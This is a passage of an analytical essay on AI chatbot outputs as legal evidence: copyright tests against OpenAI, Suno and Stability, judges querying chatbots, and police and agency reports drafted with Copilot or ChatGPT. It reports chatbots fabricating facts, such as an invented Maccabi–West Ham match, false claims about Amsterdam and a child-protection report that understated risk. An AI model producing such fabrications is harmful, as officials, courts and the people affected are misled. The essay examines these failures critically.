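Conversations with ordinary users are better evidence of typical behaviour if the sample is fair. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI skewed the sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs by deleting or compressing billions of conversations and by substituting other logs for millions that the plaintiffs had requested. If these allegations, which OpenAI denies, are true, the sample's size does not fix the problem, because a random sample of any size will underestimate copying when conversations that contain copied articles are disproportionately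 missing from the pool.

The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. The jury would have to accept this finding, but it would be a penalty for the alleged misconduct rather than a measurement of how often users received copied text.

### Song lyrics from simple prompts

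In November 2025 a Munich court accepted a much simpler test. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and for the chorus and individual verses, according to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five of the lyrics. For the other four, it reproduced some passages and invented others. When the lawyers asked about "36 Grad", it gave the 25-word chorus exactly but made up the first verse.

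OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these outputs by trying its prompts several times and by setting up some of the chatbots as experts on song lyrics. To show how much a user can control, OpenAI gave a model 13 small puzzles whose answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example supported GEMA, because GEMA's few simple questions involved no such elaborate steering. GEMA's initial questions contained little more than a title, without the disguised lyrics that OpenAI had put in its puzzles.

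As a control, GEMA's lawyers had also switched off web search in the customised chatbots, so the lyrics had to come from the model and not from a lyrics website. The instruction to act as an expert made the test less like ordinary use, but it contained no lyrics. Repetition does not explain the result either, because OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data, and the court considered them too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

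The number of attempts did not matter because GEMA did not need to prove how often users receive lyrics. Under the law the court applied, a company can make a work available to the public by giving people the means to retrieve it, whether or not they do. The wording of the prompts did matter, because the court accepted that responsibility for a copy might pass to a user who provokes the output. It held that these simple questions had not provoked it. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

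### Choosing the most striking output

In July 2026 the same court ruled mostly for GEMA in a case against Suno, a service that generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, and GEMA claimed that Suno then reproduced the original music. LG München I (2026) recorded that they entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of four other songs. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt. From all of these, GEMA chose the recording of each song that showed the copying most strikingly, though it said that the other prompts had produced infringing music too.

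Such a choice can mislead more when there are more attempts to choose from. Suppose each recording has a 1% chance of being a striking copy. The chance of getting at least one in n recordings is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 97% for the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" but only 8% for the 8 recordings of "Mambo No. 5". At least one striking copy of "Atemlos" would therefore be likely even if copying were rare, while a striking copy of "Mambo No. 5" after so few attempts would suggest that copying was more common. GEMA could have estimated the rate much better by having someone who did not know the purpose of the test grade every recording.

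GEMA argued that users regularly enter original lyrics, and cited posts on forums and social media. Such posts prove that some people do this but don't reliably show how many. GEMA also argued that the lyrics had not caused the software to produce the melody, because they determine only which syllables are stressed. A tester could check this by entering the lyrics of similar songs released after Suno finished training the model. If the software's output resembled the real melodies just as closely, the lyrics and style alone could explain the resemblance.

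### Whether test prompts resemble real ones

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had a harder task in London because it had to connect its tests with real users. It had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. The model had learned from watermarked photographs, so some of its images carried distorted copies of the Getty or iStock watermark. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty had dropped several of its copyright claims by the end of the trial but still claimed that the watermarks infringed its trade marks. For that claim, it had to prove that each version of the model had generated at least one image in the UK with each watermark.

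Getty's tests had produced many watermarked images from the earlier versions. But Ms Varty, who chose or wrote many of the prompts, testified that she was interested only in making watermarks appear, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. The experts on both sides agreed that the tests proved only that watermarks were possible. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore looked for evidence, for each type of prompt, that real users wrote anything like it.

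| Type of test prompt | Evidence of similar prompts from real users | Did the judge accept it as realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Captions copied from Getty's websites | One short match in 10,000 prompts, a common phrase | No |
| Getty captions reworded by ChatGPT | None | No |
| New prompts in the style of Getty's captions | None | No |
| Short prompts with the words "news photo" | A user's images from a version outside the case | Yes |
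| Short prompts with the words "vector art" | Images from two users | Yes |

The evidence about copied captions came from comparing the prompts of two image generators' users. Getty found that 690 of 470,000 prompts from users of its own generator matched five or more words of a Getty caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users, the only match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. The judge concluded that the two groups behaved differently and that there was no evidence of Stable Diffusion users pasting in Getty's captions.

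This was a sensible way to assess the prompts, but the sample could not rule out that some users copied captions. If 3 in every 10,000 prompts were copied captions, a random sample of 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, so finding none is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. According to Getty, users of Stability's web service had created 170 million images by October 2022. Even at a tenth of that rate, about 5,000 of those images would have come from copied captions. Getty lost on this point because it had the burden of proof and had shown only that a user might copy a caption.

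The judge accepted "news photo" and "vector art" because people outside the lawsuit had used them. She inferred that at least one UK user of the earlier versions had also used them and got a watermark. Some users had reported watermarks after typing ordinary prompts, including one who asked for a photo of two girls hugging. Stability had also conceded that its first versions produced watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent.

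Stability objected that the model was not meant for making realistic pictures of news events. The judge saw no reason to think that would stop people from "playing around" with the model. OpenAI similarly complained that the Times's prompts violated its terms of use. A company's terms describe how it wants people to use the product, but a realistic test should include whatever people actually do with it.

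### Tests that find nothing

Stability also ran 1,000 random prompts, from a collection written by users of early versions, through four versions of the model and generated 4,000 images with each. No watermarks appeared. One of the four, version 1.4, belonged to the group that Stability admitted had a watermark problem, so the test missed a known problem. By the same formula, finding none with 1,000 prompts is compatible with watermarks in up to 0.3% of cases. The 4,000 images do not justify a much lower limit, because images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Both experts also thought that the collection probably contained too many prompts from artists.

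A test that finds nothing is more informative if the tester was trying hard to find something. In its main tests, Getty tried 2,600 times to get watermarks from two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, and failed every time. Further tests produced one watermarked image from SD XL and three from 1.6, all from prompts that copied or reworded captions. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated the problem, so ordinary users of these versions must have seen watermarks very rarely, if at all.

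Getty argued that the lack of complaints about the later versions meant little because users throw spoiled images away. The judge agreed that they probably do, but users had complained online about the earlier versions, and Getty's staff and lawyers had searched for similar reports about the later ones and found none. She allowed the trade mark claim to proceed only for the earlier versions.

A sample of real images might have settled the question. In 2024, Stability's lawyers wrote that the company held over 243 million images generated by users of its web service, but that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not pursue the images, and the judge held Getty to that choice because it could have asked for a sample. At the same speed, 100,000 random images would take about 12 minutes to transfer. If none had a watermark, the overall rate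 was probably below 3 in 100,000. If a few did, Getty would have had the evidence of real use that its case lacked.

### Testing a product that changes

A test result applies to the version tested. For SD XL, Getty's only example from outside its own experiments was a picture of a musician that clearly carried Getty's watermark. But the picture dated from 4 March 2023, more than a month before SD XL's first public release. Stability's staff had discussed it in an internal chat while removing watermarked images from the training data. The judge therefore gave the picture no weight as evidence about the version that users later received.

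Companies also change their products in response to tests. Stability blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples of copied images, which is one reason Getty dropped its copyright claim over the outputs. OpenAI promised to fix the bug that it accused the Times of exploiting. OpenAI had also withdrawn one of the two models in the GEMA case from ChatGPT in Germany before the court ruled.

A regulator checking whether a company has fixed a problem should try new prompts as well as the old ones. If the heater manufacturer blocks only the three questions that led to bad answers, a regulator who repeats the same test will find nothing wrong, but a customer who words the question differently could still get dangerous advice.

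A new random sample of customers' questions avoids this difficulty, but small samples often miss improvements in rare errors. If the manufacturer reduces its rate of bad answers from 0.3% to 0.1%, the expected number in 1,000 questions falls from three to one, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The regulator would need about 8,000 questions before the change and another 8,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

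## Judges who put questions to chatbots themselves

In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf questioned Copilot to find out whether it was a reliable source. Other judges have asked chatbots about issues in the case itself, such as the meaning of a word in a contract or the lifespan of a solar panel. A party can usually challenge an opponent's evidence before the ruling, but may learn that the judge consulted a chatbot only by reading the judgment.

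### Whether a trampoline is "landscaping"

The best-known experiments are by Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South. In that court's 2024 case *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. An injured child sued him, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

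The court ruled for the insurer without defining "landscaping", because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about his attempts to define it. After consulting dictionaries, he was unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or improve a place's appearance. He doubted that the trampoline was landscaping when he saw photographs of it, but he could not explain why.

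One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It defined the word as altering the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but called the trampoline question "a matter of opinion".

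Newsom came to think the second question might have been a mistake, because a chatbot, like a dictionary, is better at explaining a word than at applying it to a dispute. If the manual in the heater example forbids leaving the heater "unattended", a judge could reasonably ask a chatbot what that word ordinarily means, but asking whether a heater is unattended while the tenant sleeps beside it comes close to asking who should win the case.

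Newsom still saw good reasons to consult chatbots alongside dictionaries. Chatbot models train on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads. A query costs little or nothing, while a survey of ordinary speakers would be impractical in most cases. Judges rarely explain why they quote one dictionary and not another, so a judge who publishes every prompt and answer may be more open than one who quotes a dictionary without explanation. Newsom published his prompts and answers, and advised others to try several prompts and models and report the range of results.

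### Thirty answers on "physically restrained"

Newsom followed part of his own advice in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Joseph Deleon* (2024). Deleon had robbed a convenience store in about a minute by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. There was no sign that he had touched the cashier, but the trial judge increased his sentence because he had "physically restrained" a victim. The appeals court had to uphold the increase because of earlier rulings, which Newsom thought were wrong.

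He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked chatbots for its ordinary meaning. When Claude answered the same question slightly differently the second time, he worried that it had no accurate answer. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, using a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but he found that they consistently described restraint through bodily contact or a physical object, a definition that pointing a gun does not meet.

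Newsom decided that the variation was harmless and even encouraging. Chatbots' default settings make their answers vary somewhat, and people in a survey would also word their definitions differently while agreeing on the core meaning.

The comparison with a survey is weak because Claude's ten answers all come from one model rather than ten different people, so they could share an error, as could the totals in *Weber*.

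Some of the variation could also matter in court. At least two of Claude's answers listed "blocking their path" as a form of physical restraint, which requires no contact. If a robber with a gun stood in the only doorway, one of Claude's answers would support a longer sentence and another might not. Federal appeals courts disagree about how broadly to read the phrase, and some have upheld longer sentences for robbers who blocked a door or a victim's path. Newsom was looking for what the answers had in common, an approach likely to miss such a difference.

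### Whose usage the answer reflects

Newsom's main argument is that training data reflect how ordinary people use words. But ChatGPT's definition of landscaping closely resembles one that Snell had already quoted from Wikipedia, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Bard's is even closer. If both models learned the wording from Wikipedia or from pages that copied it, Newsom received a reference-book definition he already had, without its source, and asking a second model was a poor check on the first.

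Many of the answers about physical restraint mention law enforcement and medical care. This may be because police, hospitals and regulators write the phrase more often than other people say it. Developers also tune chatbots after the initial training, so their answers don't simply reflect how people use a phrase.

Newsom acknowledged that people who write little online may be underrepresented. He also asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it mentioned only the sled. In parts of the United States the word can also mean a knitted cap. The Merriam-Webster dictionary he consulted gave both meanings and labelled the cap as regional, so it was more useful here.

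Critics also doubt that the answers are stable enough. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes in a question's format could produce very different conclusions, and that the models' answers matched human judgments moderately at best. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, advise against accepting chatbots' answers at face value. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) calls widespread use of chatbots by judges undesirable for now, but predicts that it will happen anyway and recommends best practices.

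Newsom is right that dictionaries have faults too, and a chatbot could help a judge notice a meaning that the dictionaries omit. The judge could then look for real examples of that usage, which the parties could read and dispute.

### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals considered a question of fact. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with the windows open a few inches on a September day when the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C). She returned at least an hour and twenty minutes later, after firefighters had freed the dog. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. Two of the three appeal judges overturned the conviction because the prosecutors had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had shown signs of distress.

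Judge Deahl dissented, partly because he thought everyone knew that leaving a dog in these conditions was dangerous. He asked ChatGPT about them, and it answered that they were "very harmful". His three law clerks asked the same question, and each got a yes. For comparison, he asked about an earlier case in which the court had overturned the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT answered that the harm depended on several factors, which also fitted his view of the law.

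The majority also compared ChatGPT's answer with the ruling in an earlier case about a stolen Dodge Intrepid, where the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove the ten-year-old car was worth $1,000 or more. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, which did not match the ruling. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT answered that it probably was, depending on its condition and mileage. When he added the same phrase to the question about the dog, the answer was still yes.

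The changed answer about the Intrepid illustrates how a chatbot's answer can depend on the wording of the question. Deahl had a good reason to use the phrase, since it is the legal standard, but he added it after seeing the majority's result and did not report using it for the German shepherd. His question about Cinnamon also left out the shade, which was central to the majority's reasoning. ChatGPT might well have answered yes even if he had mentioned the shade, but a general answer about dogs in hot cars could not establish how hot Ross's car became.

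Deahl accepted that ChatGPT was a poor guide to common knowledge, because it could also state obscure facts, such as that the 41st element is niobium. He treated its answer as a modest check on whether his own belief was true.

The majority's web research also had problems. The majority cited a US Department of Energy page stating that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and suggested that the inside of the car could have been 73°F. The page did not mention parked cars, and Deahl replied that nobody has opened a car parked on a hot street and felt cool air. The majority declined to vouch for its web sources and noted that the parties might have disproved them at a trial.

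### The lifespan of solar panels

In June 2024 a Dutch judge used ChatGPT's answers to calculate damages. Jacobs's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict* describes a dispute in Gelderland between a homeowner who had added a floor to his house and a neighbour whose solar panels had become less efficient. According to CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* (2025), the judge used ChatGPT to estimate the panels' lifespan and the current price of electricity.

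Such figures can change an award substantially. A loss of €100 worth of electricity a year comes to €1,000 if the panels have ten years left and €1,500 if they have fifteen. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) point out in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that the judgment gives neither the prompt nor the version of ChatGPT. They add that ChatGPT could not search the web at the time. Any electricity price in its answer must therefore have come from training data or the prompt, and could have been out of date.

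Some Dutch commentators compared the judge's use of a chatbot to looking up a fact on Google, and thought it acceptable if the parties could comment. Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison because a chatbot's answer is not an original source that anyone can verify, so the parties would be commenting on a figure with no traceable basis. They accept that Dutch judges have wide discretion to estimate damages, but argue that this discretion exists mainly to deal with uncertainty and does not replace finding the facts.

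This objection is much stronger here than in *Snell*. Readers can compare a sentence about the meaning of "landscaping" with their own usage, but most people cannot tell whether a panel's stated lifespan is right. The judge could have asked the parties for the manufacturer's specifications and an electricity bill.

### A question about bail in India

In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court was considering bail for Jaswinder Singh, accused of murder after a fatal assault. Verdictum's *Punjab & Haryana HC Turns To AI ChatGPT To Assess Bail Jurisprudence* reproduces his question to ChatGPT: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?" ChatGPT replied that the jurisprudence depended on the circumstances and the local law. According to Scroll.in's *Punjab and Haryana High Court uses ChatGPT for bail order*, it added that a judge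 could still grant bail if the defendants were unlikely to flee or endanger the community.

Chitkara refused bail. The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?* quotes his stricter view that someone who appears to have acted with cruelty "ordinarily should not be granted bail". Udayavani's *To assess worldwide view on bail in case of assault* (2023) reports that he wrote that he referred to ChatGPT only to give a broader picture, not to express an opinion on the merits. According to SCC Online, he had apparently decided the application before he turned to the chatbot.

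He later told The Christian Science Monitor (*AI in the courtroom*) that he had wondered whether he was relying too heavily on his own "consistent view" of cruelty and bail. Seeking a second view was sensible, but his prompt was poorly suited to finding one. He named no countries to compare and assumed that the assailants had been cruel, which a court deciding on bail before trial can judge only provisionally. The chatbot's general answer was compatible with either granting or refusing bail. Decisions from courts in other countries would have been a better test of his view.

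### Judicial notice and independent research

US judges can accept some facts without proof, which lawyers call judicial notice. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this for facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, either because people in the area generally know them or because a source of unquestionable accuracy confirms them. A party that asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the judge should take notice. The trial judge in *Ross* took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout of the day's temperature. The printout did not establish the temperature inside the car, which also depended on the shade, the windows and how long the car had been there.

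A chatbot's answer can change when someone repeats or rewords the question, so it is not a source of unquestionable accuracy. If a fact is beyond dispute, the judge should be able to cite a more reliable source for it.

Rule 2.9 of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some version, forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently, including online. Under such a rule, a judge should not ask a chatbot how long a litigant's solar panels will last. But judges may research the law themselves, and courts generally treat the meaning of a statute or an unambiguous contract as a question of law, so judges can consult a dictionary without asking the parties.

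Newsom's experiments blur this distinction, because how ordinary people use "landscaping" is partly a factual question about English speakers. Rule 201 covers only the facts of the particular case, not general facts that judges use to interpret the law, so the parties have a weaker right to respond to a chatbot's definition than to a temperature of which a judge has taken judicial notice.

Scher (2026) argues that relying on a language model may amount to an improper ex parte communication, meaning contact between a judge and someone else about a case without the parties. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot is not a person, but in both situations the parties cannot respond to what the judge was told. Rule 2.9 of the Model Code is a useful precedent because it lets a judge get written advice from a disinterested legal expert if the parties receive advance notice and can respond to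 the advice.

A judge could treat a chatbot the same way, sending the parties the prompts and answers before ruling and letting them suggest other prompts. This would lose some of the speed that makes chatbots attractive, but if the prompts first appear in the judgment, the parties see them too late to influence it. Newsom and Deahl did at least publish their prompts, and neither used a chatbot's answer to decide who won. According to SCC Online, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales reportedly included a ChatGPT summary of an area of law in a judgment but acknowledged this only later, at a conference.

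### Confidential files and invented cases

In *Ross*, Judge Howard did not object to his colleagues' general questions but warned against giving a chatbot confidential material. His court names the judges hearing an appeal only a week before the argument. If a judge uploaded the briefs before then to a service that trains on users' data, someone with access to that data might learn who was on the panel. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) recounts that the lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write judicial opinions. A judge who did the same could expose the court's deliberations and would be delegating far more of the decision to the chatbot than Newsom did.

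The debate over word meanings was still open in August 2026, when Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) examined whether courts could use chatbots to interpret insurance policies. But appeal courts can already deal with fabricated material in a judge's order. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled Judge Henry Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes and sent the case to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a nonexistent case. Wingate had written in October 2025 that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft one of the orders.

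Lawyers can discover an invented case by looking it up. However, if a judge takes a plausible but wrong lifespan for a solar panel from ChatGPT without saying so, the losing party may have no reason to suspect where the number came from.

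## Police and public bodies that acted on chatbot answers

Officials often act on information long before a court examines it, and the people affected may never see the documents that contain it. If part of such a document came from a chatbot and is wrong, the mistake may come to light only if a journalist, an inspector or the official's employer looks for it.

### A football match that never took place

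The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council had convened a Safety Advisory Group, in which police and other agencies advise on safety at big events. On 16 October, after hearing from West Midlands Police, the group advised that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets.

The decision caused a public outcry, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The police wrote in their report that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

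The claim came from Microsoft Copilot. In a letter to MPs, the force's chief constable, Guildford (2026), explained that an intelligence manager had used Copilot on 5 September to research when Maccabi last played in the UK. The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics for the match, received the result by email and noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it on 17 September at a meeting of the gold group, which set the overall strategy. The claim went into the written report just over five weeks later.

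Guildford's letter does not include the prompt. As he describes it, the question was not leading, but it invited Copilot to supply a date and an opponent.

The police also had a better source, a national football policing system where officers normally look up past matches. The officer in this case had found nothing there. At a Home Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026, Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, said that Maccabi had clearly played in Britain but that the system had no record of any incidents. The MP Paul Kohler asked whether the lack of recorded incidents was itself the answer. It was a good answer for assessing risk, since a lack of recorded trouble matters more than the date of the last match.

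### How much the invented match mattered

The written report came eight days after the ban, so it cannot have caused the original decision. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed recordings of the group's meetings for the government. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) found that the police had not mentioned the match in their oral briefing on 16 October. But he thought the commanders would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group's chair had also promised to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

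Even so, the sentence about West Ham recorded only that a match had taken place, which was not grounds for a ban. The police were also still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters when the intelligence manager ran the search, so he was probably not looking for a reason to ban them.

The report's claims about Amsterdam mattered far more. Violence had broken out there around Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024, and the police gave their assessment of that violence as the main reason for changing their plans. Cooke compared the report with official Dutch documents and with what Dutch commanders told his inspectors.

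| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mentioned one assault on one driver |
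| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The committee relied on confidential evidence for this and did not trace every claim to its origin. The gold commander had already included some AI-generated material about Amsterdam in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. Copilot therefore had more opportunity to influence the decision through these claims than through the football match.

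The chatbot was not the only source of error. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption" about several days of policing. Dutch commanders told Cooke they had mentioned 5,000 officers only in connection with a match in Paris. It is hard to establish what they said at their meeting with West Midlands Police, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after copying them into an email.

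Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation. He concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, readily accepting information that fitted what they already expected of Maccabi's fans. This helps explain why errors from several sources remained in the report.

The force's usual checks might have caught the errors. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told MPs that intelligence staff normally assess each item and look for corroboration. But Cooke found that some material in the report had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not helped prepare it.

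### Two denials and a correction

The report leaked, and in November 2025 The Sunday Times put some of its claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. When asked about the West Ham match, Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the information came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI", and attributed the mistake to a Google search. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

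That was a sensible question, given Google's AI-written summaries, but the chief constable's answer relied on what somebody else had said. Cooke's inspectors learned more by interviewing people involved in the planning. One of them said that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford wrote that he learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. It also found that others in the force knew about the search by the second hearing, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

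On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford left that month with a payment of £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The JC reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, switched off Copilot across the force until guidelines were in place.

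The force had not authorised the use of AI when the intelligence manager ran the search. In a later parliamentary debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a speaker said the force had still been considering it. Yet Copilot was evidently available on its computers, because Green had to turn it off. Senior officers may have assumed that nobody was using it because they had not approved it.

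In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. The IOPC has made no findings against any of the five, and its notices do not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

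### A child protection report drafted with ChatGPT

In December 2023, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in Victoria, Australia, told the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court uses such reports to help decide whether a child needs protection. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences.

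The regulator investigated the department's conduct, not ChatGPT as a product. It found that the child protection report drafted with ChatGPT contained inaccurate personal information that downplayed the risks to the child (iTnews, *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*). The errors did not change the outcome of the case.

An error of this kind is harder to notice than an invented football match, because each sentence might be loosely based on something in the case notes while the report as a whole makes the home sound safer than it was. Chatbots often produce smooth, positive prose, which may be dangerous in a document meant to describe threats to a child.

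The worker had also entered sensitive personal information into ChatGPT, including a name. This would have been a problem even if the answer had been accurate, because the information left the department's control as soon as the worker submitted it.

OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps both to ensure that personal information was accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. It ordered the department to block staff from using several tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, for two years, according to HCAMag's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*. An opposition politician questioned the Minister for Children about the order in October 2024, as the Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records.

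Blocking the websites also stopped harmless uses, such as rewording a public leaflet. But a written policy would have depended on each worker remembering it under pressure, and the West Midlands case suggests that simply not approving a tool gives little protection. A block does not stop workers from using a chatbot on a personal phone, so managers still have to check the reports.

### Use-of-force reports in Chicago

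In the autumn of 2025, journalists, protesters and clergy sued the US government over immigration agents' use of force at protests around Chicago. The agents' written reports were part of the government's defence. Federal judge Sara Ellis compared the reports with video from the agents' body cameras and, in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), found the government's evidence "simply not credible".

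One agent reported that protesters outside an immigration facility were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them just standing there, at least thirty feet away, when agents first fired pepper balls and tear gas. Agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them. The video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside after they had already used tear gas. The government itself had directed Ellis to several of the videos that contradicted its account.

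In a footnote, Ellis described body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had first given it a brief one-sentence description and several images. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT "further undermines their credibility" and might explain why the reports were inaccurate (quoted in Above the Law).

A use-of-force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why the agent thought force was necessary. One sentence and a few still images contain little of this, so ChatGPT would have had to fill the gaps with details common in such reports. If those details included a hostile crowd, the agent might have signed an account of a typical confrontation rather than the one that took place.

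Ellis was right to write only that ChatGPT use "may" explain the errors. The footnote does not establish how many agents used it, and people can write false reports or give false testimony without it. A supervisor testified in person that protesters had carried shields with nails in them, but the video showed no nails in any of the shields.

In the lawsuit, Ellis restricted the agents' use of force, relying heavily on the videos, and ordered the release of 43 of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She based her order on all the evidence, and it would almost certainly have been the same without the footnote.

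### Accuracy, reasons and credibility

The duty OVIC enforced is the easiest to apply to chatbot use. OVIC had to show only that the department had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that personal information was accurate, not that anyone meant to deceive the court or that the child came to harm. The duty also falls on the organisation, which can train staff and block websites, and not only on the worker who typed the prompt.

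Privacy law protects only information about identifiable people. A claim about a football match that never took place is not personal information, and a claim about what hundreds of unnamed fans did in Amsterdam usually is not either. A regulator with OVIC's powers could therefore have done little about the errors that mattered most in Birmingham.

A duty to give reasons is broader, because it covers whatever the decision was based on. When a public body has to put its reasons in writing, others can check them, which is how The Sunday Times and the Dutch police found errors in the West Midlands report. But the duty works badly if the reasons come after the decision. The committee observed that the advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. The police then produced a document with more errors than their oral briefings,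 while under pressure to defend their earlier recommendation.

English courts are wary of reasons that a public body supplies after the event. They can set aside a decision for a clear mistake of fact, but normally only if the mistake played a material part in it. If Maccabi's supporters had challenged the ban, they could easily have proved that the West Ham match never happened, but they would have struggled to show that the mistake affected the decision. The Amsterdam claims would have been a stronger ground.

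In October 2026 the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The detective allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, there may be no invented fact to find, so the main safeguard is to require reasons. The detective should be able to explain each decision from the evidence in the file, much as an expert should be able to defend an opinion without the chatbot.

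Derbyshire police had faced a different allegation in June, that an officer had used AI to create false evidence. *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the force removed that officer from frontline duties. It is unclear whether both reports concern the same person. Deliberately fabricating evidence would be far more serious than trusting a wrong answer, and having checked the answer would not excuse it.

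Ellis could find the government's witnesses less credible without a rule about AI or a finding that ChatGPT had caused any particular error. She wrote that minor inconsistencies add up until it becomes hard to believe almost anything. A loss of credibility can therefore lead a court to doubt much more than one report. But this approach requires someone to have better evidence to compare with the official account. Without the body-camera video, Ellis would have had to choose between the agents' word and the protesters'.

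### Checks before a claim enters the file

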